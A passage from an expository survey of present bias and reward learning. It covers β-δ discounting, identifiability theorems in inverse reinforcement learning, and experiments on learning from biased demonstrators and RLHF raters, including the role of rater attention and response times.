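Asking people in advance which of their two choices they would rather follow has the same problem, because they answer before the discomfort begins. So does treating demand for commitment as proof that the plan was right. Researchers could instead point out the inconsistency and ask people to reconsider, but people might give the answer they think the researchers want. Happiness surveys don't settle the question either, because someone still has to decide how much an hour of discomfort should count against better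 health later.

Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that some economists may support the long-run criterion out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their values on others. They cite the saying that people on their deathbeds rarely regret spending too little time at the office. Deathbed regrets are also judgments made far from the moment of choice, so they can't settle whether the long-run preference should count, but they suggest that people judging from a distance may not favor hard work.

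### Errors that look like impatience

Some evidence of mistakes holds whether the plan or the later choice is the one that counts. Economists often estimate β from how much more steeply people discount money over short delays than over long ones. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea 2024) tested whether this pattern arises because delayed payments are hard to value.

The researchers gave 500 people two kinds of task in random order. In one, people made hypothetical choices between money now and money later, such as $50 in 12 months. In the other, they chose between a sum of money and, for example, $50 that had been "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 percent each time. Both options paid out immediately, and some participants received what they had chosen. The shrunken $50 was worth 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, so valuing it at any other amount could cost them money.

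The results of the two tasks were very similar. In the task without delays, people undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. The annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 4.8 percentage points for every additional 12 rounds of shrinking. In the task with delays, it fell by 5.6 points for every additional year.

Errors like these can look like present bias. Suppose $100 shrinks to $96 after one round and to $61 after twelve, but someone values it at $90 after one round and $70 after twelve. The β-δ formula fits these answers with a β of about 0.92. Enke and colleagues estimated a β of 0.85 from participants' actual answers, although no payment was delayed.

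People's valuations in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34, which suggests that similar errors affect choices about real delays. In a separate group that made only choices involving delays, the discount rate fell with longer delays only 10 percent as much when people were certain of their choices and repeated them consistently as it did in the other choices. The decline was also larger when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by writing $40 as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12. People who are more careful might also be more patient, so the comparison between certain and uncertain choices is weaker evidence than the task without delays.

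These errors do not explain all present bias. Enke and colleagues also compared choices between money now and money later with choices in which both payments came four to six months later. The wait between the two payments stayed the same, so difficulty judging its length should have affected both sets of choices equally. People's annual discount rates were about 4 percentage points lower when neither payment was immediate. In the task without delays, the difference was in the opposite direction. People seem to give extra weight to immediate payments, but much less than estimates based on the overall pattern of discounting suggest.

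If a low β reflects an error in valuing delayed payments, it gives no reason to respect the impatient choice. Bernheim and Rangel would also discard a choice based on such an error. But choices about distant rewards may be wrong too. In the example with $90 and $70, the estimated δ is about 0.977 per round instead of the true 0.96. Setting β to 1 would raise the value of $100 after twelve rounds from $70 to $76, further from the correct $61. In the actual experiment, the estimated δ was 0.96, so setting β to 1 would have given the correct value. In general, though, the preference to respect would be the one people would express if they valued delayed payments correctly.

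In the exercise example, however, difficulty in judging the delay does not explain why the person changes their mind, because the gap between the discomfort and the benefit is the same whether they decide the day before or on the day. The experiments also used money and food vouchers, so they did not test how people weigh discomfort they are about to feel.

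## What theory says about learning rewards from biased people

Computer scientists who study how to infer rewards from behavior have re-proved many of the economists' results in their own terms. They have also shown that knowing exactly how someone discounts the future is not always enough to work out what that person should do.

### Two fields with nearly the same equations

Rawat and Rust set the standard models of the two fields side by side. In dynamic discrete choice, people always pick the best option after taking their taste shocks into account. Let Q(a) be the value of option a without its shock, including everything the option leads to later. If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing a is

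e^(Q(a)/σ) divided by the sum of e^(Q(b)/σ) over all options b

where σ measures the size of the shocks. Computer scientists call this formula softmax. With two options and a σ of 1, it is the choice rule from the gym and piano examples.

The usual machine-learning model has no taste shocks. Instead, people get a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to σ times the entropy of their choices, a standard measure of randomness. Someone who maximizes the total of rewards and bonuses chooses each option with exactly the same probability as in the economists' model. In both models, the value of being in situation s is

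V(s) = σ ln Σ e^([r(s,a) + δ × average V(s′)]/σ)

where the sum covers every option a, r(s,a) is the option's immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. This is the soft Bellman equation.

In the piano example, the last evening was worth 2.13 to someone in form. Practicing 88 percent of the time for a reward of 2 accounts for 1.76 of that value. To an economist, the remaining 0.37 is what the person gains by practicing on evenings that suit them and skipping the rest. In the machine-learning model, it is the bonus for an 88–12 split between practicing and skipping. Some machine-learning methods treat the skipped evenings as mistakes, in which case a reminder would help. We cannot tell from choices alone which interpretation is right.

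Economists mostly use their estimates to predict what would happen if circumstances changed, while computer scientists mostly want reward functions for training machines, such as self-driving cars. In an economic example from Rawat and Rust's survey, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

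Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a system built to imitate people can use any reward function that produces similar behavior, even if it isn't their true one. A system meant to find out what people want needs the true reward function.

### Any reward fits any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how people decide. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward function into behavior, including all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer in their model already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing.

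They proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. The table applies their argument to the person who stays home when exercise costs 6. Every row is consistent with staying home, but the rows lead to different advice about a session next week.

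| Planner | Reward function | Should the person go next week? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, β = 0.6 | Effort costs 6, later benefit of 8 | Yes |
| Unbiased | Effort costs 6, later benefit of 4.8 | No |
| Stays home whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Makes no difference |
| Picks the best immediate reward | 1 for staying home, 0 for going | No |
| Picks the worst immediate reward | −1 for staying home, 0 for going | Yes |
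| Present-biased, but picks the worst option | Effort is a pleasure worth 6, later harm of 8 | No |

Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the last four rows, even though they are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the rows with a trivial planner or reward function are among the simplest explanations, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior, and turning that behavior into one of these rows takes only a few more lines of code. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the last row is about as simple as the first.

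They also conjecture that a sensible explanation must be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their evidence is that judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and that nobody has found a simple method for making those judgments. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is very short.

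Without assumptions about the planner, a system that acts for someone can't rule out serious error. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use, but it matters a great deal whether a system pursues someone's reward function or its opposite.

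An economist who uses the β-δ model avoids most of this problem by ruling out the last four rows before looking at any data. In the model, people may give extra weight to the present, but they don't choose at random or seek out what they dislike. That leaves the first two rows, the familiar choice between a bias and a low benefit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, because no observed behavior could justify them.

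The theorem covers implausible cases, such as people who always pick the worst option, but it also covers cases where reasonable people disagree, such as whether a present-biased person's mistake lies in the plan or in the later choice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree when they judge each other irrational, so they must share some assumptions that a system could in principle adopt.

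### Changing the reward without changing behavior

Suppose the observer does know the planner, and the person is unbiased with a known δ. Many reward functions still fit. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of them in 1999, using a method called potential shaping. It gives each situation s an arbitrary number h(s) and changes the reward to

r(s,a) + δ × average h(s′) − h(s)

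Suppose h is 5 when the piano player is in form and 0 when they are rusty, and δ is 1. Practicing tonight earns an extra 5 because it puts the player in form tomorrow. Tomorrow the player loses 5 whether they practice or skip. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no choice changes.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much choices leave undetermined about rewards when people follow the softmax rule. With n situations and k options in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The choice frequencies in each situation add up to 100 percent, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per situation. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can assign any values to the situations and find exactly one reward function that fits both those values and the observed choices.

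If the observer sets all those values to zero and σ to 1, the reward for each option is the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. This is the reward function of someone who ignores the future. Economists had already found that a model of such a person always fits, and Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume it.

Potential shaping can matter a lot when circumstances change, though it does no harm if the system only has to predict the same person in the same circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by a method that mixed the reward with the effects of its original body failed completely after losing two legs. A method that tried to separate the two produced a reward function from which the ant learned to crawl.

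### One discount function, three kinds of people

These results assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate extended them to any discount function, including hyperbolic discounting. In their example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can exercise or go home, and exercising brings benefits afterward. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

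At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. (Over these three steps, the weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are the same as in the β-δ model with a β of 0.75 and a δ of 2/3.)

| Type of person | What they do | Value of that, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
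| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 |

The resolute person sticks to the original plan even after their preferences change, like someone with a perfect commitment device. With exponential discounting, all three types would behave the same way, so an observer would not need to know which type a person was.

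Skalse and Abate then added noise by applying the softmax rule to the value of each option. With a σ of 1, the naive person buys a membership 73 percent of the time and the sophisticated person 27 percent. Either one exercises 27 percent of the time after buying it. Skalse and Abate's model differs slightly from the economists' model. It leaves noise out of the sophisticated person's forecasts, so that person expects never to exercise, whereas Abbring and colleagues assume that people allow for their own taste shocks.

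### Knowing the bias is not enough

Skalse and Abate proved that a person's choices leave one number per situation undetermined, even if the observer knows the person's discount function, the amount of noise in their choices, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The same is true for unbiased people. The observer can raise or lower the value of every option in a situation by the same amount and always find a reward function that produces the new values.

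For an unbiased person with a δ of 1, a loss of 5 today and a gain of 5 tomorrow cancel out, both today and on every earlier day. For someone with the same δ but a β of 0.6, a gain of 5 tomorrow cancels out a loss of 3 today. The day before, both were in the future, so together they were worth 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2. A change to the reward function that doesn't affect what a person chooses on the day can therefore change what they wanted in advance.

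The exercise example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the observer knows that β is 0.6 and that exercising costs 6, and can tell from attendance that, on the day, going is worth 1.2 less than staying home. The later benefit must then be 8 if staying home is worth 0, as earlier calculations assumed, and 8 + x/0.6 if it is worth x.

| Value of staying home (x) | Later benefit of exercise | Going compared with staying, on the day | Going compared with staying, with β set to 1 |
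|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (a pleasant evening) | 11 | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 8 | −1.2 | 2 |
| −3 (a dull evening) | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| −4.2 (a miserable evening) | 1 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

All four people go to the gym on 23 percent of days. By the long-run criterion, the first two should go more often, and the last one is right to stay home. Without present bias, the value of staying home would not affect the advice, because the later benefit would be 4.8 + x and going would be worth 1.2 less than staying home for every x, both in advance and on the day.

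Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. When an adviser weights the next period differently from the person being advised, some reward function other than the person's own produces the same behavior but calls for different advice. This holds in almost any environment where the person's choices affect what happens next and every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps. If the two agree about the next period but weight later ones differently, the problem still arises in some environments.

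The theorem also applies when an unbiased person and an adviser use different values of δ. The adviser can avoid this mismatch by adopting the person's δ. But when the person is present-biased, an adviser who follows the long-run criterion sets β to 1, and so always weighs the future differently from the person.

The theorem shows that another reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. In the table, the advice changes only if staying home is more than half as unpleasant as exercising. An observer who could rule that out could recommend the gym without knowing the exact benefit.

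### Why economists get a single answer

Skalse and Abate's result is compatible with the proof by Abbring and colleagues that a known β and δ leave only one possible set of utilities, because that proof also sets the utility of one option to zero in every situation. This fixes one number per situation, which is exactly what the choices leave open.

The normalization is harmless if the chosen option is equally good in every situation and the number of periods is fixed. Otherwise, the advice can be badly wrong. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, enjoying the benefits is the only option in the final situation, so a mechanical normalization would set its reward to zero. The table shows the rewards that even an observer who knows the discount function and each person's type would then infer from that person's choices.

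| | True reward | Inferred from the naive person | Inferred from the sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home | Go home without buying |

Both sets of inferred rewards reproduce the choice frequencies exactly. But the system would recommend what each person already tends to do, advising the naive person to keep buying memberships they don't use and the sophisticated person to stay away from the gym. A sensible economist would not set the benefits of exercise to zero, but that judgment comes from knowing about exercise, not from the choices.

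Machine-learning researchers make the same assumption, using the term "anchor actions". Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people reading serialized fiction. Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who stops gets zero from then on, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next. Their model correctly predicted how readers would respond in a field experiment. That is good evidence that the model predicts behavior, but it does not confirm that stopping is worth zero. Stopping is presumably worth more at two in the morning, when the reader needs sleep, than at eight in the evening. A model that assigns zero to both could misjudge how much people want to read late at night.

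Some predictions do not depend on the normalization. If the gym paid members an amount m one month after each visit, the value of going would rise by 0.6m for all four people in the exercise table, so they would all respond in the same way. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and a 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues, showing that observers can make certain predictions without knowing the full reward function. A system can therefore correctly predict how people will react to an incentive even if it cannot determine whether the reaction is good for them.

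### Machine-learning versions of the economists' strategies

Several of the economists' other assumptions also have counterparts in machine learning.

| Economists' assumption | Machine-learning counterpart | What the observer still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| One option has a utility of zero | Anchor action with a known reward | How the person discounts and plans |
| A variable affects the future but not today's utility | The same reward function in several environments | How the person discounts and plans |
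| Utility is the same in every period before a deadline | A reward function that does not change over a fixed number of steps | The discount factor and any final reward |
| Taste shocks follow a known distribution | Choice noise follows the softmax rule with a known σ | Whether the noise reflects tastes or mistakes |

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can determine an unbiased person's reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward, by watching that person in two environments that differ enough in what each action leads to. The observer can also do this by watching two unbiased people who have the same rewards but different known discount factors.

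The exercise example shows how a second environment helps. Suppose the later benefit now arrives only half the time, perhaps because the gym replaced some equipment with less effective machines, but a session feels the same. The four people in the earlier table all used to go on 23 percent of days. Now the one with pleasant evenings at home goes on 1 percent of days, and the one with miserable evenings goes on 18 percent. The drop in attendance depends on how much the benefit mattered, so an observer who knows β can work out both the benefit and the value of staying home.

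The observer cannot learn β this way. An unbiased person with a benefit of 4.8 and the biased person with a benefit of 8 both value staying home at 0, and both would go on 2.7 percent of days. To tell them apart, the observer would need the second environment to change when the benefit arrives, not just how likely it is. Economists' exclusion restrictions need the same kind of variation in timing to separate β from δ. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors, but that result does not establish that the approach would work for people with present bias.

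Armstrong and Mindermann seem more pessimistic than Cao and colleagues, saying that watching people in more environments need not help. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows how a person plans, but an observer who places no restrictions on how the person might plan can attribute any change in behavior between environments to planning.

Two environments that are too similar are also little use in practice. If the later benefit arrives 90 percent of the time instead of half the time, the value of going falls by only a tenth of β times the benefit. An error of 0.1 in measuring that fall then changes the estimate of β times the benefit by 1, compared with 0.2 in the original example. Cao and colleagues warn that their result depends on the environments differing enough to keep such errors small. It also assumes that the reward function stays the same. If the new equipment is more unpleasant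 to use, or the second environment contains different people, the observer may mistake a difference in tastes for a response to the future benefit.

The assumption that rewards stay the same until a deadline resembles Tsubota's approach in economics. Kuno Kim and colleagues made this assumption in 2021 for environments without chance events, and Cao and colleagues extended the work to environments with chance events. If people's actions lead to sufficiently varied situations, how their behavior changes as the deadline approaches determines the reward function up to a constant. Both results assume exponential discounting, so a system that applied them to a biased person would attribute the effects of β to the rewards.

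### When the behavioral model is slightly wrong

In practice, a system will have only an approximate model of how people decide. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, examines how accurate the model has to be. It notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications and that few researchers had studied the consequences. In their 2025 paper, Skalse and Abate suggest further work on the case where a system assumes the wrong discount function for a biased person.

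Some errors matter much more than others. In the exercise example, the system infers a benefit of 4.8/β, so an error in β changes that benefit by roughly the same proportion. If the system assumes a β of 0.7 instead of 0.6, it infers a benefit of 6.9 instead of 8 and still recommends a session that costs 6. The advice changes only if the assumed β is above 0.8.

The effect of an error in δ grows with the delay. Suppose the benefit arrives after 60 days and the true δ is 0.99 per day. A system that assumes 0.97 will infer a benefit too large by a factor of (0.99/0.97)^60, or about 3.4. A 2 percent error in δ therefore distorts the inferred benefit far more here than a 17 percent error in β.

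The assumed noise, σ, also affects the inferred rewards. When all rewards are unknown, a wrong σ multiplies them all by the same number, which does not change which option is best. But if the effort of exercise is already known to be 6, the error affects only the benefit. Attendance of 23 percent implies that going is worth −1.2 if σ is 1 and −2.4 if σ is 2. With a σ of 2 and a β of 0.6, the inferred benefit is 6, equal to the effort, so the system has no reason to recommend exercise. Smaller errors can combine to give the same result, since a σ of 1.5 and a β of 0.7 also imply a benefit of 6.

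A system can also be wrong about what people expect of themselves. In Skalse and Abate's example, suppose the system knows the discount function and the true rewards for exercising and for its benefits, but mistakes the naive person for a sophisticated one. The person buys a membership 73 percent of the time, and the system assumes they know they won't use it. It therefore concludes that they enjoy buying memberships, and infers a reward of 1 for buying one when the true reward is −1.

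Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that a system with a wrong model of people's rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Researchers have tried to improve the behavioral model by adding specific biases by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning it still requires assumptions, because if the planner can take any form, every reward function can be made to fit people's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt as promising because it starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data.

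## Experiments in learning from biased demonstrators and raters

Researchers have usually tested reward-learning systems on simulated people, because checking an inferred reward function requires knowing the true one. Experiments with real people are more realistic but mostly measure other things, such as how well a system predicts a person's next choice.

### Routes past a donut shop

Alice and Beth, the two walkers from the introduction, are invented characters in a 2016 experiment. Evans and colleagues built a system that inferred a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their route to lunch. It compared many possible walkers, who differed in how much they liked each restaurant, which restaurants they thought were open, how steeply they discounted, how erratic they were, and whether they were naive, sophisticated or unbiased. The system calculated how likely each one was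 to take the observed route, then used Bayes' rule to update the probability that each matched the real walker.

Routes are unusually informative because they show evidence of plans. Alice heads for the vegetarian café and then turns into a donut shop, although the same chain has a branch closer to where she started. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. The first part of her route therefore works like a choice made in advance, which she revises when she turns. Beth's longer route works like a commitment. As usual, other explanations are possible. Alice may not have known about the nearer branch, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

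In one test, the same walker ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The system assigned a 59 percent probability to this person preferring the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

The researchers couldn't check an invented walker's preferences, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three walks. Fifty-four percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another test, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips to the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's and Beth's routes. Without that background, other participants more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the system also ranked these explanations higher. Temptation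 explains Alice's route only if she likes the café more than donuts, but not much more. The system's inferences resemble everyday judgments, which may themselves be wrong.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A system that assumes the wrong bias can do as badly as one that assumes none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

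Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from behavior. Their demonstrators were all simulated and came in twelve kinds, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without random noise. They moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

The system represents the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces moves. Once trained, the network can also work backward. The system holds it fixed and adjusts the rewards until the moves match what the demonstrator did. Both of the algorithms they tested assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and each needs one more assumption:

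- **Algorithm 1** assumes that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks. It learns how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 such tasks and then infers the rewards in another 1,000.
- **Algorithm 2** assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

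The table shows the reward a system could earn by acting optimally on the rewards it had inferred, as a share of the maximum possible. The first two columns use the same kind of network but fix the behavioral model in advance. The last column replaces the network with an exact planning calculation that also ignores bias.

| Simulated demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy but unbiased | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner, no bias |
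|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Naive, no noise | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 48.0% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption. But Algorithm 2 did no better than assuming noise alone for the noisy naive demonstrator. When the researchers removed its initial training on optimal behavior, its average score fell to 2.6 percent, so most of its success came from assuming that people are nearly optimal.

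Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning a bias was smaller than the loss from the network's imprecise planning. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9. The exact planner also did better with the noise-free naive demonstrator, even though it ignored that demonstrator's bias. A system can score well on this task by finding the most valuable square, and a demonstrator who usually reaches that square reveals which one it is. Better networks would reduce the planning loss, but the system would still need an assumption about the demonstrator.

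Algorithm 1's assumption is the more interesting one for present bias. It requires knowing what someone wants in thousands of tasks, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. For real people, choices made in advance could perhaps provide this information, if the designer accepts that the long-run preference is the one that counts.

### Biases that make preferences easier to infer

A known bias can make it easier to infer what someone wants. Suppose an observer knows that a session of exercise takes effort equivalent to 6 units now and gives a later benefit of either 8 or 11. An unbiased person would exercise in either case, so the observer would learn nothing about the benefit from their choice. Someone with a β of 0.6 would exercise only if the benefit were 11, because 0.6 × 11 is 6.6 and 0.6 × 8 is 4.8. An observer who knows β can therefore learn the benefit from a single choice.

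With other numbers, the bias hides the size of the benefit. If the benefit is either 4 or 8, an unbiased person's choice reveals which, but the biased person stays home in both cases. An observer who knows about the bias still thinks the two values are equally likely after seeing the choice. An observer who assumes there is no bias becomes certain that the benefit is 4, and if it is really 8, their belief is less accurate than it was before they saw the choice.

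Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects with simulated people. They altered the standard planning equation to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting, and varied the strength of each. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight kinds had at least one strength at which an observer who modeled them correctly learned more than from a rational person. (The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.)

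The next experiment used a simulated driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the maneuver looked much the same whatever the driver wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, one who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake. Seeing what such a driver did removed half of the observer's uncertainty.

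These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a biased person's errors as random, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. In many cases, however, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random errors. This is encouraging for a system that knows its users are present-biased but not how strongly, though it doesn't help a system decide whether they are biased.

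### Limited foresight in real people

More recent work has used real participants. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method combines a single reward function with four planners that look different distances ahead, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway, whereas standard methods assume that people take all future rewards into account. A separate component learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

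On scenarios held back from training, the method predicted 64.7 percent of pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard method. On the highway, it predicted 71.8 percent, compared with 62.9 percent. But a system that imitated participants without inferring any rewards did better than both, predicting 68.9 percent of pedestrians' actions and 79.4 percent of those on the highway.

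Nobody knows these participants' true reward functions, so the experiment can't show whether the inferred ones became more accurate. The new method inferred rewards similar to the standard method's, with a correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan.

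Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires. On the highway, how much a person's foresight changed near another car correlated with impulsivity at 0.42, after accounting for their score in the task. But that measure varied a lot between training runs, and the corresponding result for pedestrians was not statistically significant.

Short foresight is also different from present bias. A driver who plans three seconds ahead overlooks what happens in the fourth, so a warning would help. Someone who skips the gym usually knows about the later benefit but gives it less weight.

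### Raters who miss the difference

Developers of language models mostly infer human preferences from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual choice rule is the one from the gym example, with v as the difference in reward between the answers. If raters split evenly, the reward model scores the answers as about equally good.

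Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to notice. In this model, v is the true difference multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default for habits such as favoring confident answers. Raters pick the better answer 55 percent of the time whether the difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, or the difference is 2 and attention is 0.1. Their choices reveal only the product of difference and attention, just as gym attendance reveals only β times the benefit.

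Raters' uneven attention can lead a reward model to rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and A to C 60 percent of the time, but they prefer B to C 88 percent of the time because C's flaw is obvious beside B. Although the majority is right about every pair, the standard reward model, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, ranks B above A, with scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and zero for C.

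Xing looked for such distortions in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. No single set of scores could fully explain the votes, and chance alone was unlikely to produce so large a discrepancy (p = 0.008). But the discrepancy was small, and pooling votes from different people on different questions could also have caused it.

Inattention shrinks the whole difference between two options, so without a default it can't make most raters choose the worse one. But present bias can reverse a choice because it shrinks only the later consequences.

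### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence reaches a threshold sooner when the options differ more in value.

Xing illustrates this with an existing data set in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single response time carried only about 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, but a single choice carried almost none.

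Response times matter when raters disagree. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30 percent prefer B by 4 units. Under the usual choice rule, A gets 52 percent of the votes, although B is better by half a unit on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that all raters use the same threshold.

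They confirmed this in simulations and then used real data from 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year. They compared each estimate with the average of the participants' individual estimates, using a similarity score where 1 means that the two give the same relative weight to money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate based on response times scored about 0.998. The estimate from choices alone leveled off at about 0.994, so both were close to the average. The experiment did not test for present bias, because the earlier payment was always today and there were no choices between two future payments to compare with.

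Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used response times to help a language model adapt to new people. In a real data set of 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks, the model predicted the choices of people outside its training data from 16 of their other choices. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 percent. With four example choices, it raised accuracy from 58.1 to 60.5 percent.

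Response times have been less useful when raters compare text. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to reproduce that order as well as the choices. With simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as the standard one. With times from real raters of language-model answers, it performed poorly, possibly because the raters also had to explain their choices and grade the answers in several categories. Agreement among the four raters of each pair was a better guide to preference strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

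None of these signals can separate present bias from preference on its own. On the day, the biased person and the unbiased one who gets less out of the gym place the same value on going. In the drift-diffusion model, two people with the same value and the same threshold make the same choices and take equally long over them. Agreement among raters doesn't help either if they share the bias.

Response times might be more useful in a revision design, where people choose in advance and again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky showed that counting changed plans is misleading because it ignores how strongly people feel on each occasion. Recording how long people take to decide each time could supply some of that information without asking them for prices. This would work only if people were equally careful on both occasions, but they may well think more about a decision that takes effect immediately.

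### Training raters to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people behave more like the behavioral model instead of making the model more realistic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They had people compare short clips of a vehicle making deliveries in a simple game. The researchers had taught the participants the scoring rules, so the true reward function was known.

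The study considered two main rules for judging a clip. One, called partial return, adds up the points earned during the clip. The other, called regret, measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. The two rules can rank clips differently when one vehicle collects a few coins and the other makes progress toward a destination worth 50 points. A rater who follows partial return acts as if consequences after the clip had no weight, while regret gives them full weight.

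Showing participants the relevant number for each clip, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices toward whichever rule the researchers had picked. The number comes from the true reward function, so of these two methods, only training would be possible in practice. Changing the wording of the question had weaker effects that were significant only in some cases.

When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged clips from another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate, though untrained participants' judgments were already fairly close to it. Training in regret led to better reward functions, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so closer agreement with a rule did not guarantee better learning.

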